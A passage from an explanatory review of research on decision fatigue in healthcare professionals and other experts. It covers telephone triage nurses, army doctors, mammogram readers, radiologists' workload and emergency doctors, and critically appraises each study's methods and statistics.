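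The number of calls taken and hours worked since the start of the shift made no significant difference. If this is right, a nurse late in her shift who has just had a break decides much like one who has just arrived. That suggests the cause is time worked without a break, in which case frequent breaks would help more than shorter shifts. The extra referrals are safest for the caller but cost the health service more, so whether they are worse decisions depends on how many of those callers needed to be seen.

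In the Israeli army data, doctors referred 2.3% of soldiers to an emergency department at 8:00, 3.0% at noon, 2.4% at 13:00 and 3.0% at 16:00. Gutman and colleagues suggest that doctors tire during the morning, recover over lunch and tire again. But they assumed that lunch fell between 12:00 and 13:00, when the number of visits dropped. Soldiers who see a doctor during the lunch break may well be the urgent cases, which would produce the noon peak without any fatigue. The researchers had no data on how ill the soldiers were, which makes the referral rates hard to interpret.

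The same doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8:00 and 8.0% at 16:00. Gutman and colleagues interpret this as doctors drifting toward decisions that suit the army. A simpler explanation is that people who wake up ill go to the doctor early, while those who arrive at 16:00 have already got through most of the working day. The idea that tired doctors refuse requests is also hard to reconcile with the opioid study, in which tired doctors supposedly give patients what they want.

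Doctors also differ widely from the average. Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021), in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 doctors at American specialist clinics. Sixteen of them ordered more diagnostic tests per visit in the first hour, a split that would be unlikely by chance. After adjustment, the difference was statistically significant for only four individual doctors, and one of those four ordered more tests in the last hour, with more than 20 per visit compared with about 15 in the first. Ordering fewer tests is not necessarily worse. Trinh and colleagues cite estimates that between 10% and 50% of tests are unnecessary.

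### Which of these changes are mistakes?

The table below gives each effect on the same scale, with a judgment about quality. The sizes are approximate because they come from converting odds into Cohen's d.

| Decision | Change later in the day or session | d | Is the later decision worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for respiratory infections, Linder and colleagues | Up about 5 points | 0.1 | Yes, for viral infections |
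| Opioids for a new pain | Up 1.3 points | 0.16 | Unknown without the severity of the pain |
| Mammograms for women who are due | Down about 16 points | 0.36 | Probably, unless the patient declined |
| Statins in Australia | Odds down 21.9% per 15 patients | 0.13 | Possibly, since doctors tend to prescribe too few |
| Booking an operation | Down about 20 points | 0.5 | Unknown |
| Same-day referral by Scottish nurses | Odds up 49% between breaks | 0.22 | Safer for the caller but more costly |
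| Sick leave for soldiers | Down 4.4 points | 0.27 | Unknown |

Only the antibiotic and screening studies come close to counting mistakes. To tell whether a decision was a mistake, researchers would still need to know what condition the patient had and what the patient wanted.

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative studies. In 45% of the quantitative tests, the evidence of decision fatigue was significant. Only about 5% would be significant by chance if fatigue never affected decisions and nothing else varied with time. But the 45% does not measure how often fatigue matters, because a different mix of patients at different hours can also produce a significant result, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds nothing, while a small study can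 easily miss a real effect.

The review also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. Some count hours, while others count patients or calls since a break. Even the number of patients is a rough measure, because doctors make an average of 13 clinical decisions per patient, according to research that *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (2026) cites. Maier and colleagues propose to define decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier decisions grows. This definition is clearer, but it does not require the decisions to get worse, and researchers still have to establish which option takes less effort.

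### The Swedish helpline test

The most careful test is a 2025 study by Andersson and colleagues of nurses at 1177, Sweden's medical helpline. Two of the researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had also studied the surgeons. The paper is a registered report, which means the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data or anyone knew the result.

In the first version of their plan, Andersson and colleagues predicted that fatigue would push nurses' ratings toward both the highest and the lowest urgency. They also expected tired nurses to gather less information, which would shorten calls, and to process it less efficiently, which would lengthen them. Two of the reviewers, Julia Allan and Mona Maier, pointed out that several of these predictions contradicted one another. After the review, Andersson and colleagues kept only two predictions. Tired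 nurses would give higher urgency ratings, and they would more often use their default, meaning the rating each nurse gives most often to that type of complaint, such as chest pain.

The main comparison was between nurses on overlapping shifts, on weekdays between 13:00 and 17:00, when both groups took callers from the same queue. Nurses on the morning shift had on average been at work for 6.5 hours and taken 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for those on the afternoon shift. The same nurses generally work both kinds of shift, so the groups are unlikely to differ much in temperament or skill.

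The full data set covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Of those calls, 9,648 were in the overlap, had an urgency rating and met the other criteria. The odds of a default rating were 1.07 times as high for the morning nurses (95% credible interval 0.94 to 1.20). Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true odds ratio lies within that interval. An odds ratio of 1.07 would raise the share of default ratings from 48% to about 50%.

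The morning nurses also rated calls as slightly more urgent (d = 0.05, interval −0.002 to 0.102). The difference was 0.07 points on the helpline's scale from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"), equivalent to a tired nurse rating one call in 14 one step higher than a fresh nurse would.

These differences are very small compared with the differences between individual nurses. Among nurses with more than 200 calls, a quarter gave the top rating to fewer than 11.5% of callers, and another quarter gave it to more than 19.5%.

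In the same data, nurses gave the top rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise reflects a change in who calls rather than fatigue among the nurses. For example, people with more serious complaints may have no other source of help when local clinics are closed. A simpler analysis that only compared times of day would have looked like strong evidence for fatigue, because the difference between morning and midnight is a d of 0.24, nearly five times the estimate from the overlapping shifts.

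Nurses also gave more top ratings to later calls within an afternoon or night shift, though not within a morning shift. Allan asked why callers' complaints should explain this pattern too, given that nurses start work at different times. The researchers answered that starting times cluster in two or three blocks, so later calls in a shift still tend to come later in the day. Comparing nurses on the overlapping shifts avoids this problem and gives a larger difference in hours worked.

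### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

An ordinary significance test cannot show that an effect is absent, so Andersson and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor states how many times as likely the data are under one hypothesis as under another. It also tells people how far to change their minds:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × Bayes factor

In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now give the fatigue effect a probability of about 4%, and someone who was 90% sure that fatigue matters (odds of 9 to 1) should now give it 29% (odds of 9 to 22).

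These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a Bayes factor also depends on the effect sizes assumed under the fatigue hypothesis. In the urgency analysis, the researchers assumed a spread of possible effects around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The urgency scale covers only 4 points, so about two-thirds of that distribution lies on impossibly large effects. This leaves little probability for small effects, so when the observed effect is small, the Bayes factor easily favors "no effect".

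Suppose instead that the fatigue hypothesis predicts effects of around d = 0.2, or an odds ratio of around 1.5. Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of this size, about half as large as the effect among surgeons. With this prediction, the small difference in urgency between the two shifts gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is almost no evidence either way. The result for default ratings gives a factor of about 2.4 in favour of no effect, which is also weak evidence.

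The credible intervals are a better guide. For urgency, the interval ends at about 0.1, so a full day's work probably has less than half the effect the researchers were looking for. A very small effect is still quite possible, and for urgency the data slightly favor one, but it would probably matter little given how widely individual nurses differ.

### Sweden and Scotland

The Swedish and Scottish studies of nurses who advise callers by telephone disagree only about breaks. The comparison between the two Swedish shifts concerns hours and calls since the start of work, and the Scottish study did not find a significant effect of those either.

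To test the effect of breaks, Andersson and colleagues studied busy periods in which a nurse handled at least five calls before a break and five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls. Nurses rated calls slightly less urgent before the break than after it (d = −0.04, interval −0.10 to 0.02), and the odds of a default rating were 9% lower before the break. Both differences are in the opposite direction to the predictions and could easily be due to chance.

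This comparison of the five calls before a break with the five after it is weaker than the one between shifts. The five calls after the break are the nurse's first to fifth since resting. If she took only five calls between her previous break and this one, the five before the break were also her first to fifth, so the two groups should not differ. If she took eight, the five before the break were her fourth to eighth, so they came three calls later on average.

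If the odds of a cautious decision rose by 5.5% per call, as in the Scottish data, a gap of three calls would raise them by 17%, or a d of about 0.09. A gap of one call would give a d of 0.03, still just above the top of the Swedish interval. The Swedish data therefore count against the Scottish result, but less strongly than the Bayes factors of 26 and 48 for the two break comparisons suggest.

The break times in the Swedish data are also partly guesses, because the records contained only the times of calls. The researchers treated any gap of 8 to 40 minutes as a break, but some nurses may have spent that time on paperwork or training. If so, some of the calls counted as "after a break" came from nurses who had not rested, which would hide part of any real benefit. The researchers had first planned to count gaps of up to an hour, but shortened the limit after Allan and Maier objected that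 the longest standard break was 30 minutes.

The two studies also measured slightly different decisions. The Scottish study recorded whether the nurse arranged for the caller to see someone that day, while the Swedish one used a five-step rating. Neither measured whether the decision was correct. The nurses seem to have kept the same thresholds, but they may have become worse at telling serious complaints from harmless ones. Tired Swedish nurses could have made more of these mistakes while giving the same average rating, because ratings that were too high would offset ratings that were too low.

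Andersson and colleagues conclude that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on health policy without evidence from the workplace in question. Allan, who called the study elegant and its conclusions justified, replied that changes over the working day would be relevant to policy even if boredom or a lack of motivation caused them. Andersson and colleagues added a sentence saying so.

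The nurses' work may also have been less tiring than the number of calls suggests. In a typical shift of six to eight hours, a nurse took 21 calls averaging about eight minutes each, so she spent less than three hours on the phone. She had nearly five minutes between calls on average, though she used some of that time to write up the case.

The Swedish nurses also had software that guides them through the caller's symptoms. By structuring the questions, it may reduce the effort of each call and leave a tired nurse less room to decide differently. The researchers had no data on how nurses used it. According to Allan, nurses in the comparable British service use such software too, so it cannot easily explain why the Scottish study found an effect of breaks and the Swedish one did not.

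## Do diagnosticians miss more as a session goes on?

In tests with prepared sets of medical images, readers sometimes miss many more abnormalities late in a session. In real breast screening, they miss slightly more or no more, and they raise fewer false alarms. Telephone nurses seldom learn whether their ratings were right, but a radiologist's decision is easier to check because a biopsy can confirm a cancer and later symptoms can reveal a missed one. Researchers can therefore count misses and false alarms separately, which lets them distinguish readers who have become stricter about calling an image abnormal from readers who have become worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

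### Tests with prepared images

Elizabeth Krupinski's research group tested radiologists and trainees before they had read any patients' images that day and again after a full day of reading. In 2010 the group reported that long workdays made readers less accurate at detecting bone fractures on X-rays and made their eyes focus less accurately. Two years later, it used the same design with chest CT scans, which readers searched for small lumps called nodules.

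Those experiments compared the start of a day with its end. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) used the raw data to examine detection performance within each session. They also reanalysed an earlier chest X-ray test by Krupinski's group and some mammogram tests.

| Images | Cases in a session | Sensitivity by the end | Specificity by the end |
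|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 100 | Down 8 points | Up 5 points, possibly by chance |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | No clear change | Up 27 points |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | Down 41 points | Up 3 points, possibly by chance |
| Mammograms | 50 | Down 7 points, possibly by chance | Up 7 points, possibly by chance |
| Mammograms | 27 | Up 15 points | Up 8 points |

A stricter threshold alone probably doesn't explain the CT result. Suppose readers began by catching 80% of nodules and clearing 90% of normal scans. If only their threshold had changed, a fall to catching 39% of nodules would have meant clearing about 99% of normal scans. That is a rise of about 9 points, compared with 3 in the data. Unless readers hardly ever raised false alarms to begin with, they seem to have become worse at telling scans with nodules from normal ones.

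Among scans with a nodule, the share that readers rated as certainly normal rose from 10% in the first 25 cases to 41% in the last 25. The readers may have failed to notice these nodules, since we would expect more ratings in the middle of the scale if they had only grown more cautious. The computer scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed, so a reader whose attention lapsed could not slow down to make up for it.

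But 41 points is probably not a reliable estimate of the effect of fatigue. The CT test used only a few different case orders, so harder nodules may have come late by chance. The problem is worse in the bone test, where the researchers always showed 30 easier cases before 30 harder ones. The analysis adjusted for the change in difficulty, but that change is hard to separate from the passage of time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues chose these studies because they had the raw data, and none of the studies was designed to measure change within a session.

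In the test with 50 mammograms, cameras tracked where eight radiologists looked. The radiologists took just as long to find a suspicious area late in the session as early on, but they spent about 0.6 seconds less looking at each one. In every test with recorded times, readers spent less time on each case as the session went on, with drops of 9% to 23%.

### The laboratory effect

People may read images differently in a study than at work, which researchers call the laboratory effect. Readers in a study know that no patient will go untreated because of a mistake, so they have less reason to be careful. Abnormalities are also much more common in studies than in practice. Half the cases in the three longest tests contained one, whereas fewer than one in a hundred women who attend breast screening in England are found to have cancer.

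A reading study's predictions can be far from what happens in practice, as they were in Dutch breast cancer screening. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, describe how the national programme adopted a target recall rate of 2% after a reading study predicted that this would find 4.52 cancers per thousand women. In 2011, radiologists recalled 2.14% of women and found 6.3 cancers per thousand, about 40% more than predicted. The laboratory effect may explain some of the difference, but the programme had also just switched to digital mammography.

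Laboratory studies could exaggerate or understate fatigue. Readers might tire or lose interest sooner in the laboratory because the stakes are low, but the vigilance decrement and the effect of rare targets should both be stronger in practice, where cancers are much rarer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues pointed this out in their reanalysis and concluded that studies of clinical work were needed.

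Studies of ordinary clinical records have their own weakness, because the records usually contain only a yes or no. Sechopoulos and colleagues collected finer judgments without disturbing the work much. During real screening sessions, 21 Dutch radiologists swiped a bar on a tablet, running from "normal" to "malignant", to show how likely each woman was to have cancer, while a webcam photographed the case number on the radiologist's screen. This produced 42,215 ratings, and a trial run suggested that the tablet slowed reading by only about 8%. With ratings and confirmed diagnoses, researchers can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at every possible threshold, and so separate a change in strictness from a change in discrimination.

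### Reading in the opposite order

In England, two experts read each woman's mammograms, and a third expert or a group settles most disagreements. A computer arranges the mammograms in batches, usually of 30 to 50 women, and both experts normally read each batch in the same order. If their attention fades toward the end of a batch, it fades on the same women's mammograms, so both may miss the same cancer.

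Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in 46 screening centres. In a randomly chosen half of the batches, the second expert read the cases in the opposite order from the first. In the other half, both experts read in the same order, which was sometimes backwards so that they could not tell from the direction which group a batch belonged to.

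The trial covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches. When the experts read a batch in opposite orders, they found cancer in 0.88% of the women, compared with 0.87% when they read in the same order. The difference was 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Earlier records had suggested that reading in opposite orders would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, so the trial gives good evidence against a benefit of that size. Reading in opposite orders also made no difference among the first and last five women in each batch, where it should have helped most.

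Reversing the order can help only if experts miss more cancers late in a batch, and these experts showed no measurable increase in misses. The odds that the first expert would detect a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first woman (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05). A batch of 40 takes about 20 to 30 minutes, and in laboratory studies of vigilance, most of the decline in performance has usually occurred by then.

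The experts recalled fewer women as they worked through a batch. The first expert's recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first woman to 4.6% for the 40th. Adjusting for the women's age and whether they had attended before reduced the fall in the odds of recall from 17% to 11%, so differences between the women explained some of the decline.

In the trial, the two experts disagreed about 3.43% of women when they read in opposite orders and 3.48% when they read in the same order. This similarity is puzzling given the falling recall rate. If both experts start out more willing to recall women because of the same doubtful images, they should agree more when they read in the same order, since in opposite orders one would see those images early and the other late. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts differ in their thresholds and in which abnormalities they notice, so each expert's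 extra early recalls involve different women. If so, many of those recalls reflect one expert's passing suspicion, and dropping them should lead to few missed cancers.

Two flaws in the trial could hide a benefit. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not receive the two readings as planned, and in 30 centres the second expert could easily see the first expert's decision. But the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid the first decision. A bigger limitation is that the trial reversed the order only within single batches, whereas many experts read several batches in a row.

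### Two hundred mammograms without a break

In 2024, Taylor Phillips and colleagues used the trial's records to study these longer sessions. They counted how many women's cases the first expert had read since the last gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women, including 8,761 whose cancer was found at screening and 2,046 whose cancer was found through symptoms within three years.

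As described earlier, experts recalled fewer women and read faster over a session of 200, with no measurable change in sensitivity. The timing of these changes looks more like people settling into a task than growing exhaustion. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.99% by the 40th woman, almost half of its total fall to 3.24%, and half of the gain in speed came in the first 20 women. However, the recall rate continued to fall slowly until the end of the session.

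In a programme that screens two million women a year, the whole fall in the recall rate means 28,400 fewer women recalled each year. If recalled, nearly all of them would go through further tests and worry for no benefit.

Breaks partly undid the change. After breaks of at least eight hours, experts initially recalled about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions after shorter breaks. Specificity for the first 30 women was 95.3% after the long breaks and 95.7% when the shorter ones were included. Rested experts were therefore more willing to recall women, but there was no clear sign that rest helped them find more cancers.

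Recall rates fell over a batch whether the first expert read it forwards (534,108 women) or backwards (524,908), so differences between the women are unlikely to have caused the decline. This check covers only about the first 60 positions because it works within a single batch. For later positions, up to 200, the argument relies more on the other check, which compared only sessions of at least a given length.

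Neither check shows what would happen if experts had to continue when they wanted to stop. Experts who felt tired could take a break, which ended the session. The figures for the 200th woman come from experts who chose to continue that long, perhaps on a day when they felt alert.

The result for sensitivity is also less certain than "no measurable change" may suggest. For every five women's cases read, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to odds about 8% lower, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher. Even with a million women, the study cannot rule out a drop in sensitivity large enough to matter for a screening programme.

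### The Norwegian data

Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists of mammograms from 610,104 women. Two radiologists scored each examination from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either of them sent it to a joint discussion. A false positive here is a score of 2 or more for a woman with no known cancer. Such women were often cleared at the discussion and not called back.

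Radiologists detected 7.2 cancers per thousand among the first three examinations of a session, compared with 3.8 per thousand after the 66th. When a radiologist read just one examination, the rate was 47.7 per thousand. Backmann and colleagues believe that staff who noticed something suspicious sometimes alerted the radiologist, who then read that woman's examination first. The resulting drop in detection could be mistaken for a steep decline in alertness. The main analysis therefore left out the first three positions, although suspicious cases may also have moved forward to the fourth or tenth place.

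After that exclusion, and adjustment for the time of day, the day of the week and the radiologist, the decline was small. Between the 10th and the 100th examination, true positives fell by about 5%, from 4.0 to 3.8 per thousand readings, and false positives fell by about 15%, from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings. The English researchers, who use the first ten cases as their baseline, put the fall in false positives at 19%.

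Backmann and colleagues also estimated sensitivity and specificity at each position, which makes it possible to calculate discrimination (d′) and the decision threshold (c).

| Position in session | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

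By this measure, radiologists at the end of a very long session can tell cancers from harmless images almost as well as before, but their threshold for giving a suspicious score more than doubles, so they need more evidence to give one. Relatively few sessions lasted for 300 examinations, and the trend is smooth partly because the statistical model assumes a steady change along the session.

The study also understates how many cancers radiologists missed. It did not include cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so a miss counted only if the other radiologist had spotted the cancer. When both missed it, the study counted the woman as healthy. Norwegian radiologists normally read examinations in the order the women attended, so both may have reached the same woman late in a session.

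Detected and missed cancers together fell from 4.60 per thousand readings at the 10th position to 4.44 at the 100th. Either cancer was less common among the later readings, or both radiologists missed the same cancer more often. If cancers were spread evenly, true sensitivity fell by about 5% of its starting value between those positions, whereas the published figures imply about 2%. Discrimination would then have declined a little too.

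### How one shift could produce both results

English experts appeared to miss no more cancers as the session went on, while Norwegian radiologists missed a few more. Taylor Phillips and colleagues suggest that both groups simply became stricter but started from different thresholds.

Experts who recall women with even the faintest signs of cancer can become stricter and miss hardly any additional cancers. The same shift causes more missed cancers among experts who start with a stricter threshold, because more cancers lie just above it.

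This difference between the two countries is hard to confirm. England screens women every three years and Norway every two, so the English experts see more cancers in each round. In Norway a suspicious score leads only to a discussion, whereas in England the expert recommends further tests. The English researchers acknowledge that such differences confound the comparison.

The English and Norwegian results may not differ much, though. Over a run of 100 women, the English estimate is 4% lower odds of detecting a cancer, with a range from 11% lower to 2% higher. The Norwegian fall of 5% is well within that range, although only the Norwegian decline was statistically significant.

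The English figures also fit a pure change in threshold. Over 200 positions, the recall rate among healthy women fell from about 4.0% to 2.6%. In the standard signal detection model, the threshold must rise by about 0.19 standard deviations to produce that drop. If a single expert starts by catching 80% of cancers, the same rise lowers this to about 74%, or 7% fewer cancers. The observed decline of about 8% in the odds of detection is close to this, though it could be due to chance.

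The safest reading of the two studies is that people who read mammograms become somewhat stricter about whom they recall during a session and probably miss a few more cancers. Whether this is a bad exchange depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. Between the first and the 200th woman, the English estimates imply about 13.5 fewer false recalls and 0.7 fewer detected cancers per thousand women, or about 19 false recalls avoided for each cancer missed. The Norwegian figures imply roughly 40 false positives avoided for each cancer missed, though rounding makes this ratio very imprecise. A second reader may still catch some of those cancers, so the harm should be smaller in a programme with two readers.

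### Why would readers become stricter?

Readers may be adjusting to how rare cancer is. In their 2014 reanalysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a laboratory version of airport screening in which untrained observers missed more targets as a session went on when 2% of bags contained one, but not when targets were common. Short bursts in which many bags contained targets removed the effect. A radiologist who comes to the screening room from a clinic for women with symptoms may likewise start out expecting more cancers than she will find, and her expectations should be more accurate after fifty normal mammograms.

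The visual system may also adapt. People who look at one kind of picture for a while become less sensitive to its usual features, which could make anything unusual stand out. In *Sequential reading effects in Dutch screening mammography*, Abbey, Webster and colleagues found that radiologists read faster and gave lower suspicion scores later in a batch, which they think adaptation could explain. EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis* reports a similar pattern for tomosynthesis, which X-rays the breast from several angles.

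However, readers would also show lower suspicion, fewer false positives and faster reading if they just became stricter and stopped searching sooner. If they were adapting, they should also become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but the Norwegian estimates of d′ show no improvement. Adaptation might still be helping readers while fatigue harms them by about the same amount, though those data can be explained without assuming this.

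Faster reading explains only part of the drop in cancers detected. The median Norwegian radiologist took 35 seconds at the 10th position and 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimated that this faster reading accounted for 17% of the link between position and true positives. The estimate is shaky because images that might show cancer also take longer to read. English experts spent longer on each woman, and Taylor Phillips and colleagues think this may have protected them from missing more cancers as they sped up.

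### The hour of the day

Results are less consistent for time of day than for position in a session. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance*, used the same Norwegian readings and found that sensitivity fell and specificity rose as the day went on, a pattern similar to the one within a session.

By contrast, an American study of more than 97,000 screening mammograms, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, found that less experienced radiologists recalled more women and raised more false alarms later in the day. The Hospitalist describes these radiologists as having worked more hours, but according to MDedge the researchers knew only the time of day, not when each shift began, so they could not tell how long a radiologist had been working. The study also separated less experienced from more experienced radiologists at five years, without accounting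 for how many mammograms each had read.

Inexperienced readers may become less sure of their judgment when tired and recall more women to be safe, while experienced readers may settle into a routine and recall fewer. This would reconcile the American and Norwegian results, but neither study tested it.

The English trial shows little sign that experts missed more cancers as the day went on. They found cancer in 0.85% of women when both experts were reading their first batch of the day, and in the same percentage when both were reading a later batch. Batches were not randomly assigned to times of day, so the two groups of women may have differed slightly. Each expert can also catch cancers the other misses, which would hide some decline in individual performance.

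### Who sets the pace?

Unlike Mackworth's observers, people who read mammograms set their own pace. Taylor Phillips and colleagues argue that this control is one reason the laboratory results did not carry over to their screening centres. An expert whose attention wanders for ten seconds can finish ten seconds later, but an observer watching a fixed stream of signals may miss a target in that time.

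The prepared tests fit this explanation loosely. Sensitivity dropped most in the test where CT scans scrolled at a fixed speed. But that test also had the most images per case, and no other test had more cases, so the pace may not have been responsible. The airport study mentioned earlier is a closer comparison, because screeners who controlled the timing got worse only when the workload was high. Even people who set their own pace can have little choice about it if they have to finish a long list by the end of the day.

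Complex images may also tire readers sooner. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a 2024 study of a shortened form of breast MRI, found that sensitivity tended to be lower in larger batches, and overall agreement with the true diagnosis tended to be worse in batches of more than 50 scans. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram, which could explain why problems appeared after fewer cases. These were trends in a prepared test, so they are weaker evidence than the screening records.

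Rules about breaks mostly predate this research. European guidance from 2006 stated that mammogram readers' performance declines after 30 to 40 minutes. Backmann and colleagues say this claim rests mainly on expert opinion. English guidance for people who examine cervical samples called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

The two large mammography studies led to different advice. Backmann and colleagues suggest reading in batches of about 60 to 70 examinations. Their data show no turning point there, as sensitivity falls from 88.6% at the 10th examination to 87.7% at the 60th and 86.9% at the 100th. The suggested batch size is based more on laboratory research on vigilance and on a small study in which 13 radiologists began to blink more after 20 tomosynthesis examinations.

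Taylor Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read images from up to 200 women without interruption if they wish. Their data support letting experts choose when to stop better than they support the limit of 200. Experts who chose to continue did not become measurably worse at finding cancer. To learn how long a session should last, researchers would have to assign readers to long and short sessions at random and then wait to see which cancers they had missed.

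## What happens when experts get more cases or longer hours?

The English mammogram readers could stop when they wanted to. Many experts have less choice, because how many cases they get, how long they can spend on each and when they go home depend on their employer or on how many people are waiting. These pressures tend to occur together. A radiologist with twice the usual number of scans must either spend less time on each or stay later, and if she stays later she may also sleep less. We need to know how much harm each pressure does on its own in order to choose a remedy.

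### More cases

*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of radiologists' workload. It covers 2,922,377 examinations that radiologists at a teleradiology practice read remotely in 2015. Later checks found major errors in 4,294 of them, or 0.15%. Shifts with at least one major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

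That looks like strong evidence that heavy workloads cause mistakes, but we should expect almost the same gap if they don't. A shift with 120 examinations offers twice as many chances for an error as a shift with 60, so busy shifts will be overrepresented among those with errors even if every examination carries the same risk. The number of examinations per shift had a standard deviation of 60.24. If the risk per examination never changed, the average size of the shift in which an error occurred would be

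mean + variance ÷ mean = 67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121

The observed figure of 119 is no higher than this. So although the study is very large, its comparison of shift volumes provides no real evidence that radiologists read each scan less accurately on busy shifts. The study of 43 hospital doctors described earlier has a similar weakness. Today's Hospitalist's *‘Decision fatigue’ in hospitalists* reports that those doctors did no worse when more of their patients were new to them.

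Dividing the errors by the number of examinations avoids the problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, did this for more than 250,000 brain and spine scans at one American hospital. Radiologists made 1.34 recorded errors per thousand scans on shifts with 11 to 19 scans, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts with more than 28. When the researchers grouped the shifts differently, the rate reached 3.03 for shifts with 67 to 90 scans.

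They describe this last figure as 226% higher than the lowest rate, but it is 126% higher, or 2.26 times as high. They also suggest that limiting shifts to 19 scans could reduce errors by 57%, but a fall from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be a reduction of 43%.

Even the corrected figures may overstate the effect. Ivanovic and colleagues searched for the dividing lines that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. Their database also contained only a small share of all mistakes, with an overall error rate of about 0.24%, compared with the 2% to 6% they cite for major errors in radiology. If scans from busy shifts were more likely to get a second look, those scans would have a higher recorded error rate even if radiologists read them just as accurately. But busy shifts probably also include more simple scans, which would hide some of the harm.

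In a more careful comparison, the same research group usually matched each scan containing an error with two error-free scans of the same type, read by the same radiologist (Medical Xpress, 2023). Higher shift volume was still associated with error (odds ratio 1.27), according to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*. Differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain that result, although busy days may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

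Trainee radiologists on night shifts showed no such link. Ruutiainen and colleagues (2013), in *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, estimated an odds ratio of 1.00 for each additional examination in a shift (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.01). But that interval includes a 1% increase per examination, which would add up to 28% higher odds of an error after 25 more examinations, so the study does not rule out an effect that would matter.

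### A surge of ambulances

To show that workload causes worse decisions, researchers need cases where doctors get more patients for reasons unrelated to the patients or the doctors. *Decision Fatigue in Physicians*, by Ye, Yi and Zhong, uses ambulance arrivals in Singapore. Public ambulances there take patients to the nearest hospital rather than a quieter one, so the number of arrivals should not depend on who is on duty or how ill the other patients are.

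The study covers 242,761 visits to one emergency department in 2011 and 2012. The 128 doctors in the study saw an average of 21 patients per shift. A nurse assessed each patient, and a scheduling system assigned the patient to a doctor. The doctors earned a fixed salary and shift allowance, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

For every ten patients an emergency department doctor had already seen in a shift, the next patient was 11.7% less likely to be admitted to the hospital, received 12.3% fewer tests and treatments, and spent 19.1% less time in the doctor's care. Since the doctors admitted 17.6% of patients overall, admissions fell by about 2 percentage points. The next patient was also 3.6% more likely to return within 14 days and 12.7% more likely to die in the department. Both increases are relative, and deaths in the department are rare, so the 12.7% increase means few additional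 deaths per thousand patients.

The effects remained when Ye and colleagues allowed for hours worked, and when they used only the differences in workload that came from ambulance arrivals. The second method, called an instrumental variable, works if ambulance arrivals affect a patient's care only by giving the doctor more patients.

That assumption is doubtful, because a surge of ambulances fills the beds, occupies the nurses and lengthens the queue for scans. Even a fully rested doctor arriving during one might send people home sooner. The study is therefore better evidence that surges harm patients than that making many decisions tires doctors.

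Ye and colleagues found that the changes were smaller after a break, which crowding alone wouldn't explain, but doctors may take their breaks when the department becomes quieter. Doctors may also behave differently when they want to finish on time. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Chan, which found that emergency doctors near the end of a shift shortened patients' care but ordered more tests and treatments, whereas the Singapore doctors ordered fewer as their patients accumulated.

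### Analysts with several forecasts to issue

*Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues, 2018) is a working-paper version of the study of 605,835 earnings forecasts mentioned earlier. It uses 386,924 forecasts from 2002 to 2015 and shows how much accuracy fell.

The researchers scored each forecast against those of other analysts for the same company at about the same time, so a company with unpredictable earnings would not make one analyst look bad. They then compared forecasts that the same analyst issued on the same day:

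change in accuracy = −0.067 × ln(1 + number of earlier forecasts that day)

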